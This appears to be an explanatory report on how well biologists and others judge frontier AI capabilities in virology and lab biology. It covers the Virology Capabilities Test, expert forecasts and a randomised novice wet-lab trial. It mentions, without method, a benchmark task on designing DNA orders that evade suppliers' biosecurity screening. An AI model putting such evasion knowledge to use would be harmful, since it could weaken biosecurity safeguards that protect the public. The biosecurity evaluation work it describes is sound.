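# How well biologists, other scientists and the public understand what frontier AI can do, and what their errors mean for policy

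## What it means to understand an AI model's capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. These models can answer questions in most academic fields, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers, scientists in fields such as biology, and the general public often disagree widely about how good the models are, and researchers have begun to measure these differences with surveys, forecasts and controlled trials.

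Biology has received particular attention because some of the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine could also help someone cause an outbreak. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Such decisions depend on someone's judgement of what a model can do. Underestimating a model's capabilities may lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards, while overestimating them may deprive researchers of a tool they could have used.

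### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what could come next. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of such a model as a mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

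Developers train this function rather than writing it by hand. They run a neural network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network to reduce its errors. A later stage of training rewards useful answers and penalises poor ones. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when given more computing time for those steps.

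A chatbot is a product with one or more models inside it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content filters and web access. Two people who say they have tried ChatGPT may therefore have tried different models.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run computer code. Engineers call the software that connects these parts "scaffolding". A chatbot without tools can explain how to analyse a set of measurements, while an agent can open the file, run the analysis, find that a column has the wrong units and start again.

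### Why the same model performs differently

Instructions and scaffolding can change a model's results a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same 139 questions from a benchmark of general office-style tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked with three kinds of scaffolding. One alternated between reasoning and acting, one split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a complete plan before acting.

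Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, so its structure may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but the results did not support this. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points on the harder questions, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models in the test, gained the most from the more structured designs.

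Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability, which includes writing better prompts, adding tools and allowing repeated attempts. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much modest extra elicitation would improve agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It suggested that evaluators of dangerous capabilities add a safety margin to their results, because the developer, or someone who steals the model, may find improvements after the test.

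Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and do not assume that models have intentions. They give the example of a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might identify one vase correctly by luck, or get one wrong because the room is dim. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of skill if he had already seen all the vases with their labels.

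Successes and failures in tests of AI models carry different weight as evidence. Reliable success on questions that were not in a model's training data shows that it can do the task, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task under those conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in how the software read the answer. Repeated failure on many questions, after skilled people have worked on the prompts and tools, is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability, but not proof.

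### Five kinds of belief

Many arguments about AI run together claims that call for different evidence. Five kinds matter here.

| Kind of belief | Example | What would show the example to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | "No current model can work out why a virology experiment failed." | A frontier model does so reliably, on new problems, after good elicitation |
| Capability by a date | "No model will be able to do that before 2028." | A model does it before 2028 |
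| Uplift | "Students do no better with a model than with a search engine." | In a randomised trial, students with a model beat students with the internet alone |
| Risk | "AI has not made a deliberate outbreak more likely." | Evidence that a model removes an obstacle that was stopping people who have the intent and the means |
| Approval | "Most people welcome AI in medical research." | A representative survey finds that most do not |

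Evidence about one row is often a poor guide to the next. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions on practical problems in virology experiments, measures present capability. It cannot measure uplift, because nobody uses the model's answers to do anything. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to write working malware by itself but still help an inexperienced programmer write it.

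Risk is the hardest of the five to check. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and it depends on more than a model's abilities. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that biological attacks are extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. This suggests that few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to do so. A decade without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because if the true chance were 1% a year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time. Analysts therefore have to test a risk estimate by checking each of its assumptions about capability, uplift, intent and existing safeguards.

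Approval differs from the rest because it depends partly on values. Surveys can be used to correct false claims about what the public wants, but not to show that a person is wrong to dislike AI in medicine. That person's reasons may still include mistaken factual beliefs.

### A virologist tries a chatbot

Suppose a virologist's experiment keeps failing. The virologist describes the problem to a free chatbot in two sentences, gets a generic list of suggestions, and tells a colleague, "It's no use in my lab."

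The remark accurately describes what happened that afternoon, but as a claim about what AI can currently do, it rests on one question, tried once, without tools, and quite possibly on a weaker model than the same company offers to paying customers. If a frontier model with the lab's notes and access to the published literature would have found the fault, then the claim that AI cannot do this is false, even though this chatbot did not do it for the person who asked.

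The remark could still be right about uplift. An experienced virologist might have found the fault just as fast alone. If a first-year student in the same lab would have saved a week, though, the virologist could correctly say the model was "no use to me" but not that it was "no use in my lab". Neither statement is evidence about next year's models. Both are also little evidence about risk, since a tool that adds nothing to an expert's work may add a good deal to a novice's, and whether any harm follows depends on who the novice is and what else they would need. The virologist may instead mean that the lab does not want unpublished data on a company's servers. That objection concerns approval rather than capability, so a higher benchmark score would not resolve it.

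Even the word "AI" may mislead, because it covers different kinds of tools. Transformer distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, which are specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein structure. A lab could find chatbots useless but still depend on AI because it consults predictions every week from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model.

Published research can similarly turn a result about particular models into a claim about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a made-up but typical case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, without reasoning steps, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". In the paper's audit of studies that test language models, 52.5% of abstracts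 drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. The audit does not show how many of those conclusions would change with stronger models, because it did not repeat the studies.

### Capability and adoption

The virologist's remark could also mean that nobody in the lab uses the model, which is a claim about adoption. The best-known account of how adoption differs from capability is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing new AI methods from innovation, which means making products, and distinguishes both from adoption and its wider spread, or diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, creating the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

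Each stage has its own speed and its own kind of evidence. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan matches benchmarks to models, uplift studies to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to the stage at which organisations have changed how they work. Passing the bar exam is evidence about a model at the first stage, but answering exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

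The lag between stages can be long. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration and training, while coding assistants became common among programmers within one to four years. People also don't always use the capabilities they have access to. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Low use is therefore poor evidence of low capability, and it also means that most users had little direct experience of what the strongest available models could do.

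Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, a forecast one can doubt while accepting the distinction. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions change slowly, but argues that their essay understates AI's impact. Slow adoption limits biological risk less than it limits economic change, because a single capable user could be enough for misuse, whereas whole industries must reorganise before productivity rises.

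### Who counts as an expert

Studies of beliefs about AI usually compare two or more of these groups: AI developers, domain scientists (researchers trained in a field such as biology), superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), officials and the public.

AI developers work with versions of the models that outsiders have never seen, and they know which prompts and tools get the best performance. But few of them have worked in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials, and their employers have a commercial interest in how powerful the models appear. Biologists can tell which laboratory steps usually go wrong and which written advice would be useless at the bench, but many have used only free models or those their university provides.

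Narayanan argues that domain experts know far more than AI experts about the power and limits of AI in their own work. This is persuasive about what the work involves, but less so about a model that the domain expert has not used. Narayanan's example of an AI expert who was wrong is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. But Narayanan does not attribute this growth to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI, so Hinton's larger error may have been about the job rather than the technology.

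The other groups have partial knowledge too. Superforecasters are practised at estimating probabilities from scattered evidence, but may not know the models or laboratory work. Officials may have intelligence about who would misuse a model, but depend on companies for much of what they learn about the model. Members of the public know best what they want from AI, but this does not make them a good source on its capabilities.

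### Calibration

Forecasts from these groups often differ by a factor of two or more. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. This single outcome cannot show which group judged better, because both groups considered either result possible.

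A long run of forecasts can. A person is well calibrated if the things to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Say that a biologist considers twenty statements of the form "a model will match experts on this test by the end of next year" and gives each a 10% chance. If two come true, the biologist is well calibrated. If eleven do, the biologist has underestimated AI. (The twenty should cover different tests and years, or one surprising model could upset them all at once.)

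A person can be well calibrated and still know very little. Suppose six of ten statements are true. Anna gives each statement a 60% chance of being true, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben gives 90% to the six true statements and 10% to the four false ones, so he is slightly too cautious, but his answers are far more useful. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and Anna scores 0.24 while Ben scores 0.01. A survey that asks each person only one question can't reliably measure an individual's calibration or Brier score, but it can show whether a group's typical answer was too high or too low.

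## Biologists' forecasts compared with what models scored

To test whether biologists judge AI correctly, researchers need a task that both biologists and models have attempted, and a record of what biologists expected models to achieve. Virology has both, with scores from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and expectations from a 2025 survey of biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters.

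### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the VCT to measure how well a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. Many science benchmarks ask for facts that a student could look up. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that working virologists also depend on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words. They pick up much of it in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

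Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work. They needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded the ones they could answer. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

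Because of this filtering, the VCT consists of unusually hard problems. A virologist who answers 22% of them correctly may still solve most of the problems that come up in an ordinary week.

SecureBio also scores its multiple-choice tests strictly, requiring the test-taker to select all the correct answers. Suppose a question lists five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist has about a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) of getting all five right. Someone who is right 85% of the time on each statement has about a 44% chance. Ten percentage points more accuracy on each statement therefore nearly doubles the score. The example is invented, but the two scores are close to those that virologists and the best model got in 2025.

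### What the virologists and the models scored

To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the methods they had named as their strongest. The virologists had not written or reviewed these questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the project. They could use the internet (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). On average, they answered 22.1% of the questions correctly.

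OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025. This score is not quite comparable with the virologists' average, because the virologists answered only questions in their own specialities. SecureBio therefore compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

Models had passed the median expert virologist well before that. The first to do so was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from February 2024, before the first models that reason at length before answering. SecureBio's staff had not expected models to have been ahead for a year.

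In SecureBio's later tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every virologist, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did the same in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June.

| Test-taker | Date | VCT score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average virologist, own speciality | Published April 2025 | 22.1% | – |
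| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |

The model outscored the virologists who took the test, but at 54% it still got nearly half the questions wrong. A lab that followed its advice without checking would sometimes act on a wrong or incomplete answer.

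All the model scores in the table come from SecureBio. Scores in developers' own reports may not be comparable, because developers use different versions of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only questions without images, gives an expert score of 21.1% on those questions, and lists 279 questions in the full test rather than 322. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several such reports against a list of what developers should disclose. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any single biology test.

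Models have also caught up with experts on older biology tests. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, plotted scores on a range of benchmarks, many of them from a 2025 comparison by the researcher Lenni Justen. In early 2023 most model scores were below human experts' scores. By mid-2025 models had clearly passed the experts on most of the benchmarks and scored close to perfect on many.

How models compared with experts depended on the test. In April 2025 AI Frontiers reported that o1 scored about 87% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, against 60% for experts. But models were slightly behind experts on two tests of laboratory protocols, scoring 78% against 79% and 34% against 38%. A biologist who said at the time that models were about as good as experts at lab protocols would have been right on those two tests but would have underestimated them on the VCT.

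### Was the human baseline fair?

Much about the VCT comparison favoured the virologists. They answered questions in their own specialities, while the models had to answer all the questions. Ho and Berg also consider the VCT more realistic than earlier tests. In one part of an older benchmark, for instance, models must spot mistakes that the designers inserted into published protocols. These mistakes may not resemble the ones people make in a lab, and anyone could look up the correct protocol.

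A sceptical virologist could still object to several things, including who counted as an expert. A year of graduate research was enough to join the project, so "expert" covers people at very different career stages, and the average does not show how well senior virologists would do.

The answer key is another weak point because each answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio found that individual virologists were worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It thinks this is because the models have learned the views of many specialists from papers, patents and online forums. A virologist or model that gave an unusual but correct answer would lose marks. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the key. If the models are right in some of those cases, answering every question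 correctly would earn less than 100%, which might partly explain why the best score in the table rose by only about ten points between April 2025 and June 2026.

The claim that a model outscored every expert is also less precise than it sounds when some experts answered only a few questions, because luck can raise or lower their scores. On World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

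Virologists rarely solve hard problems alone. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls showing colleagues pictures of failed experiments and asking several of them for advice. Virologists can also run another experiment, which neither people nor models could do in the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the source of the disclosure checklist, warns that tests designed for models may not suit people, and recommends that developers report any important differences in how people and models took them.

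A comparison with teams would answer part of this objection, and the researchers behind the 2025 forecasting study carried one out.

### The 2025 forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They mainly asked how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, but they also asked when models would reach certain levels of performance, including outscoring the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

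The median respondent did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. After the survey, the researchers worked with SecureBio to compare models with the teams and found that o3 could already do this, so the forecast was more than five years too late. Most experts also gave dates between 2030 and 2040 for the other capabilities, but models could probably already do one of them, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

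The forecast's wording was "outscore", which is slightly stronger than "match". Reading it strictly would move the date by months rather than years, because models released within about a year of o3 scored roughly ten points higher on the full test.

The experts came from leading molecular biology labs, a consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most had a doctorate. Seth Donoughe and Jon Sanders, who co-wrote the study, had helped create the VCT.

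### Do the late forecasts mean that biologists underestimate AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, drew this conclusion itself. Its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, has a section headed "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities". But the respondents had forecast a date, and inferring from a late date that biologists had a low opinion of current models requires several further assumptions.

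A date forecast combines at least three judgements: how good models are now, how fast they will improve, and how well the human team will do. Three respondents could all answer "2032" even though only one of them, Priya, underestimates current AI. She thinks that current models are useless in virology. Tom knows that they already beat the typical virologist, but expects progress to slow sharply. Mei judges the models and their progress accurately, but assumes that a top team of virologists would get 80% of the questions right.

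Mei's mistake would have been easy to make. The VCT results came out in April 2025, after the survey, so respondents could not look up how virologists had scored. Even the people who built the test expected virologists to do better than they did. Tom's position is harder to hold, because he has to believe that models have already overtaken the typical specialist but will take more than five years to overtake the best team. It therefore seems likely that at least some respondents underestimated the models that existed when they answered, though the forecasts cannot show how many did or by how much.

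The small sample is another problem. The researchers invited about 1,500 experts, but only 46 (about 3%) completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Eleven of the 46 reported expertise in biosecurity but not in wet-lab biology, so only 35 people represent wet-lab biologists.

Because 97% of those invited did not take part, the sample could be biased in either direction. People who will spend a day or more on a survey about AI and biological weapons are probably more interested in AI than most biologists are, so a random sample of biologists might have given even later dates. But people who thought the risks were exaggerated may have been especially keen to say so, in which case a random sample might have given earlier dates.

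The superforecasters made the same mistake, expecting the capabilities to take until about 2030. They were practised forecasters and presumably knew much less biology than the experts, so it is hard to blame the error on anything specific to biologists, such as pride in their own skills or unfamiliarity with forecasting. The study had no separate group of AI developers, so it cannot show whether people who build models would have done better.

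The VCT forecast was about a single event, which is too little to judge anyone's calibration. The long written questions are a weak second case, because the same rapid progress could explain both. Most forecasters erred in the opposite direction on a later trial in a real laboratory, where models helped novices less than they had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

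The 2025 study is good evidence that a small, self-selected group of experts expected one important benchmark result to come far later than it did. It is much weaker evidence about what biologists in general believed models could do at the time.

### What biologists say about current models

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could show a random sample of biologists some VCT questions, ask them to guess how a named model and their own colleagues had scored, and compare the guesses with the results. This would distinguish Priya's mistake from Mei's. No such survey seems to have appeared, although researchers have asked related questions in a few projects.

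The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on interviews with 21 experts from academia, industry and policy in late 2025. NTI used the interviews to describe what AI can do in biology, not to check whether the experts were right. SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) is the latest in a series of polls, begun in 2023, on how scientists in many fields see AI. In BioLiterate's *Annual Survey Report* on AI in biology, 38% of respondents in 2026 used AI tools every day, but that figure measures adoption rather than what people believe models can do.

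The most suggestive evidence comes from the virologists who worked on the VCT. After they finished, SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. SecureBio then asked whether they used language models in their work. They all said no, although models that could outscore most of them on the test had existed for about a year.

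SecureBio describes this evidence as anecdotal. The virologists who answered "no" may not have known how good the models were, but they may also have had other reasons not to use one at work, such as wanting to keep unpublished data private. BioLiterate found that most companies restricted access first, and spent more on tools to block public frontier models than on introducing their own AI. A virologist at such a company might have to answer "no" despite having an accurate view of the models.

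Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, a commentary on the American Society for Virology's website, that AI is most valuable for speeding up selected kinds of analysis, such as comparing viral genomes. They forecast that AI "will not substitute for biological judgment in the next decades" and say that it cannot yet explain causality.

The VCT results count against that second claim, at least in its general form. Troubleshooting an experiment means working out what caused it to fail, and models do this better than most specialists. Traverse and colleagues could reply that recognising a known cause is easier than discovering a new one. Much of their commentary is also about predicting outbreaks, which the VCT does not measure. They argue that AI cannot do this reliably while data on viruses in people, animals and the environment remain patchy, and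 a model that is better at troubleshooting would not fill those gaps. Four authors cannot speak for a profession, and most of their examples of successful AI are specialised tools for analysing genomes and proteins rather than general models like o3.

### Where models stand in biology now

Troubleshooting is a small part of a biologist's work. Newer benchmarks cover more of it, and the results are more uneven.

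*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents with coding tools and, for some tasks, web search. The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, to write a program for a laboratory robot, and to design a DNA order that suppliers' safety screening would fail to recognise. The third task had no published solution to copy. Each model attempted each task ten times.

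The biologists hired for comparison had a PhD or similar experience in industry, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They worked without help from AI, had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they completed. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and leave out attempts in which a model refused to help.

| Task | Number of biologists | Biologists' average | Range of model averages |
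|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Programming a lab robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Getting past order screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |

Every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist on it, but three of the eight models always refused the screening task and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time. The researchers also checked one result in a real lab, where o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote programs for a robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly, which worked in all three attempts. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages.

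Liu and colleagues doubt that their human scores are a good measure of what biologists can do, because all three tasks involved writing code. Biologists normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a program made for the purpose, and several submissions contained coding mistakes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that the biologists fell behind most consistently on coding and were most competitive on the screening task, which required more creativity.

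So part of the models' lead over biologists is a lead in programming. This matters little for judging what an agent can get done, since the robot runs on code whoever writes it. But it means the benchmark does not establish that models understand molecular biology better than people with PhDs in the subject.

Models do much worse on a test designed to resemble everyday research. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, presents 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. Many include material a scientist would have to hand, such as a spreadsheet, a microscope image or a file of genetic sequences. A typical task is to analyse data from a patient's tumour and recommend treatments that might work. The scientists also wrote a marking scheme for each task, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

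GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, did best of the five models tested, passing 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23.6%. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models ever passed.

The models had particular trouble with tasks that came with files or web links. GPT-Rosalind passed 28.1% of these, compared with 45.1% of text-only tasks. It was also unreliable at producing exact outputs. It met criteria that required a correct genetic sequence or chemical structure 46.9% of the time, and the other models did worse. GPT-Rosalind was better at explaining findings and at relating laboratory results to patients. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time, often because it missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished. Someone who skims such an answer could easily overrate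 it.

The benchmark's main results include no human score, so the 36.1% does not prove that models are still far behind scientists, as a biologist might think. An individual scientist might also pass only a minority of tasks drawn from seven areas of biology, and the VCT shows how misleading a low percentage can be without a human score for comparison. The results are also limited because each model had to answer in one go, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback, and because OpenAI, which makes three of the five models, helped to create the benchmark. They do not include OpenAI's newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

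Biologists' most common reservation about AI is that it lacks creativity and judgement, and the evidence for this is mixed. Models scored lower on the screening task than on the other two tasks, so Liu and Nedungadi's team concluded that models are weaker at creative work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better on the screening task than all 13 biologists. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards later set a new record on a similar screening task, although SecureBio notes that the model's method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

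Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study that had not yet been published. This is more impressive than a high score on a multiple-choice test because the answer was not available to the model, but it is a single example, chosen by people who knew what they were looking for. SecureBio's staff wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

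The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its biology section. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards could devise new biological threats. They reported that it struggled to combine known ideas creatively. OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result is better evidence of what a novice would get from the model than of what it could do with expert guidance.

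OpenAI has also begun to test scientific judgement more directly with Bio-Probe, an exploratory evaluation in which the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. If biologists forecast the same results, their accuracy could be compared with the model's using the Brier score. That would be a fairer test of biological judgement than an exam, although it would take many more than 21 results to distinguish skill from luck.

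## How much models help novices, and what experts predicted

A model that outscores virologists on a test will not necessarily help a beginner do laboratory work. To measure how much models help, researchers run randomised trials. They recruit people with little or no experience of a task, give them all internet access, and let a randomly chosen half use AI models as well. The difference between the two groups' success rates is called the uplift. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and patient, so any large difference is probably due to the models.

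Benchmarks have no comparison group of people working without a model. In the largest wet-lab trial so far, 69% of novices with AI models managed to grow human cells, compared with 55% of novices without them. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for strong evidence that AI turns beginners into lab workers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model, so these findings don't establish that the model helped. The heaviest users may have succeeded more often because they were the most determined.

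Benchmarks also don't test how well people can use a model. The virologists who wrote the VCT's questions knew which details to include. A novice may omit a detail that matters, believe a wrong answer, or understand a correct one and still ruin the sample. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by one of the researchers behind the trial, explains that a trial measures the combination of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. A disappointing result could come from a weak model or from users who don't know how to use a strong one well.

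The first uplift studies tested planning rather than lab work. In 2024 OpenAI and the think tank RAND each ran a small study that gave people written tasks about biological threats and compared those who had a model with those who had only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from having a model.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects laboratory biology, ran a much larger trial in a real lab in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on five tasks. Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

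The participants worked alone in a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them the safety rules but not the techniques, and did not tell them which materials to use. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which at the start included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without safety filters. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but could not use AI or ask anyone for help. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

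The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial cannot replicate by itself. Hong and colleagues had committed in advance to judging the models by how many people completed all three tasks.

Four people with models did so, and five without.

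| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The difference on the main measure is far from statistically significant. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

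The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on this task was wider (80% against 63%) and was significant. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but this analysis excluded similar numbers from each group (13 and 12), so the bias is probably small. The model group also grew its cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

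Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of joining DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must complete each step of a task before reaching the next. A few extra people who get started can therefore raise the completion rates for many steps at once.

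The conversations with the models may partly explain this pattern. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for joining DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first list of materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to get it right. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told a reporter that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). SecureBio and RAND later reanalyzed the transcripts and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (listed in Homeland Security Newswire, *Our Picks*).

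Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What nine successes cannot show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result depends heavily on luck. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have appeared to help.

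The model group did better than the internet group on two of the three core tasks and only slightly worse on the third, but one fewer person in it completed all three. About 14 people with models produced the virus and about 12 joined the DNA, but only 4 did both. In the internet group, about 9 produced the virus and 14 joined the DNA, and 5 did both.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models truly doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, it would detect the effect about 73% of the time.

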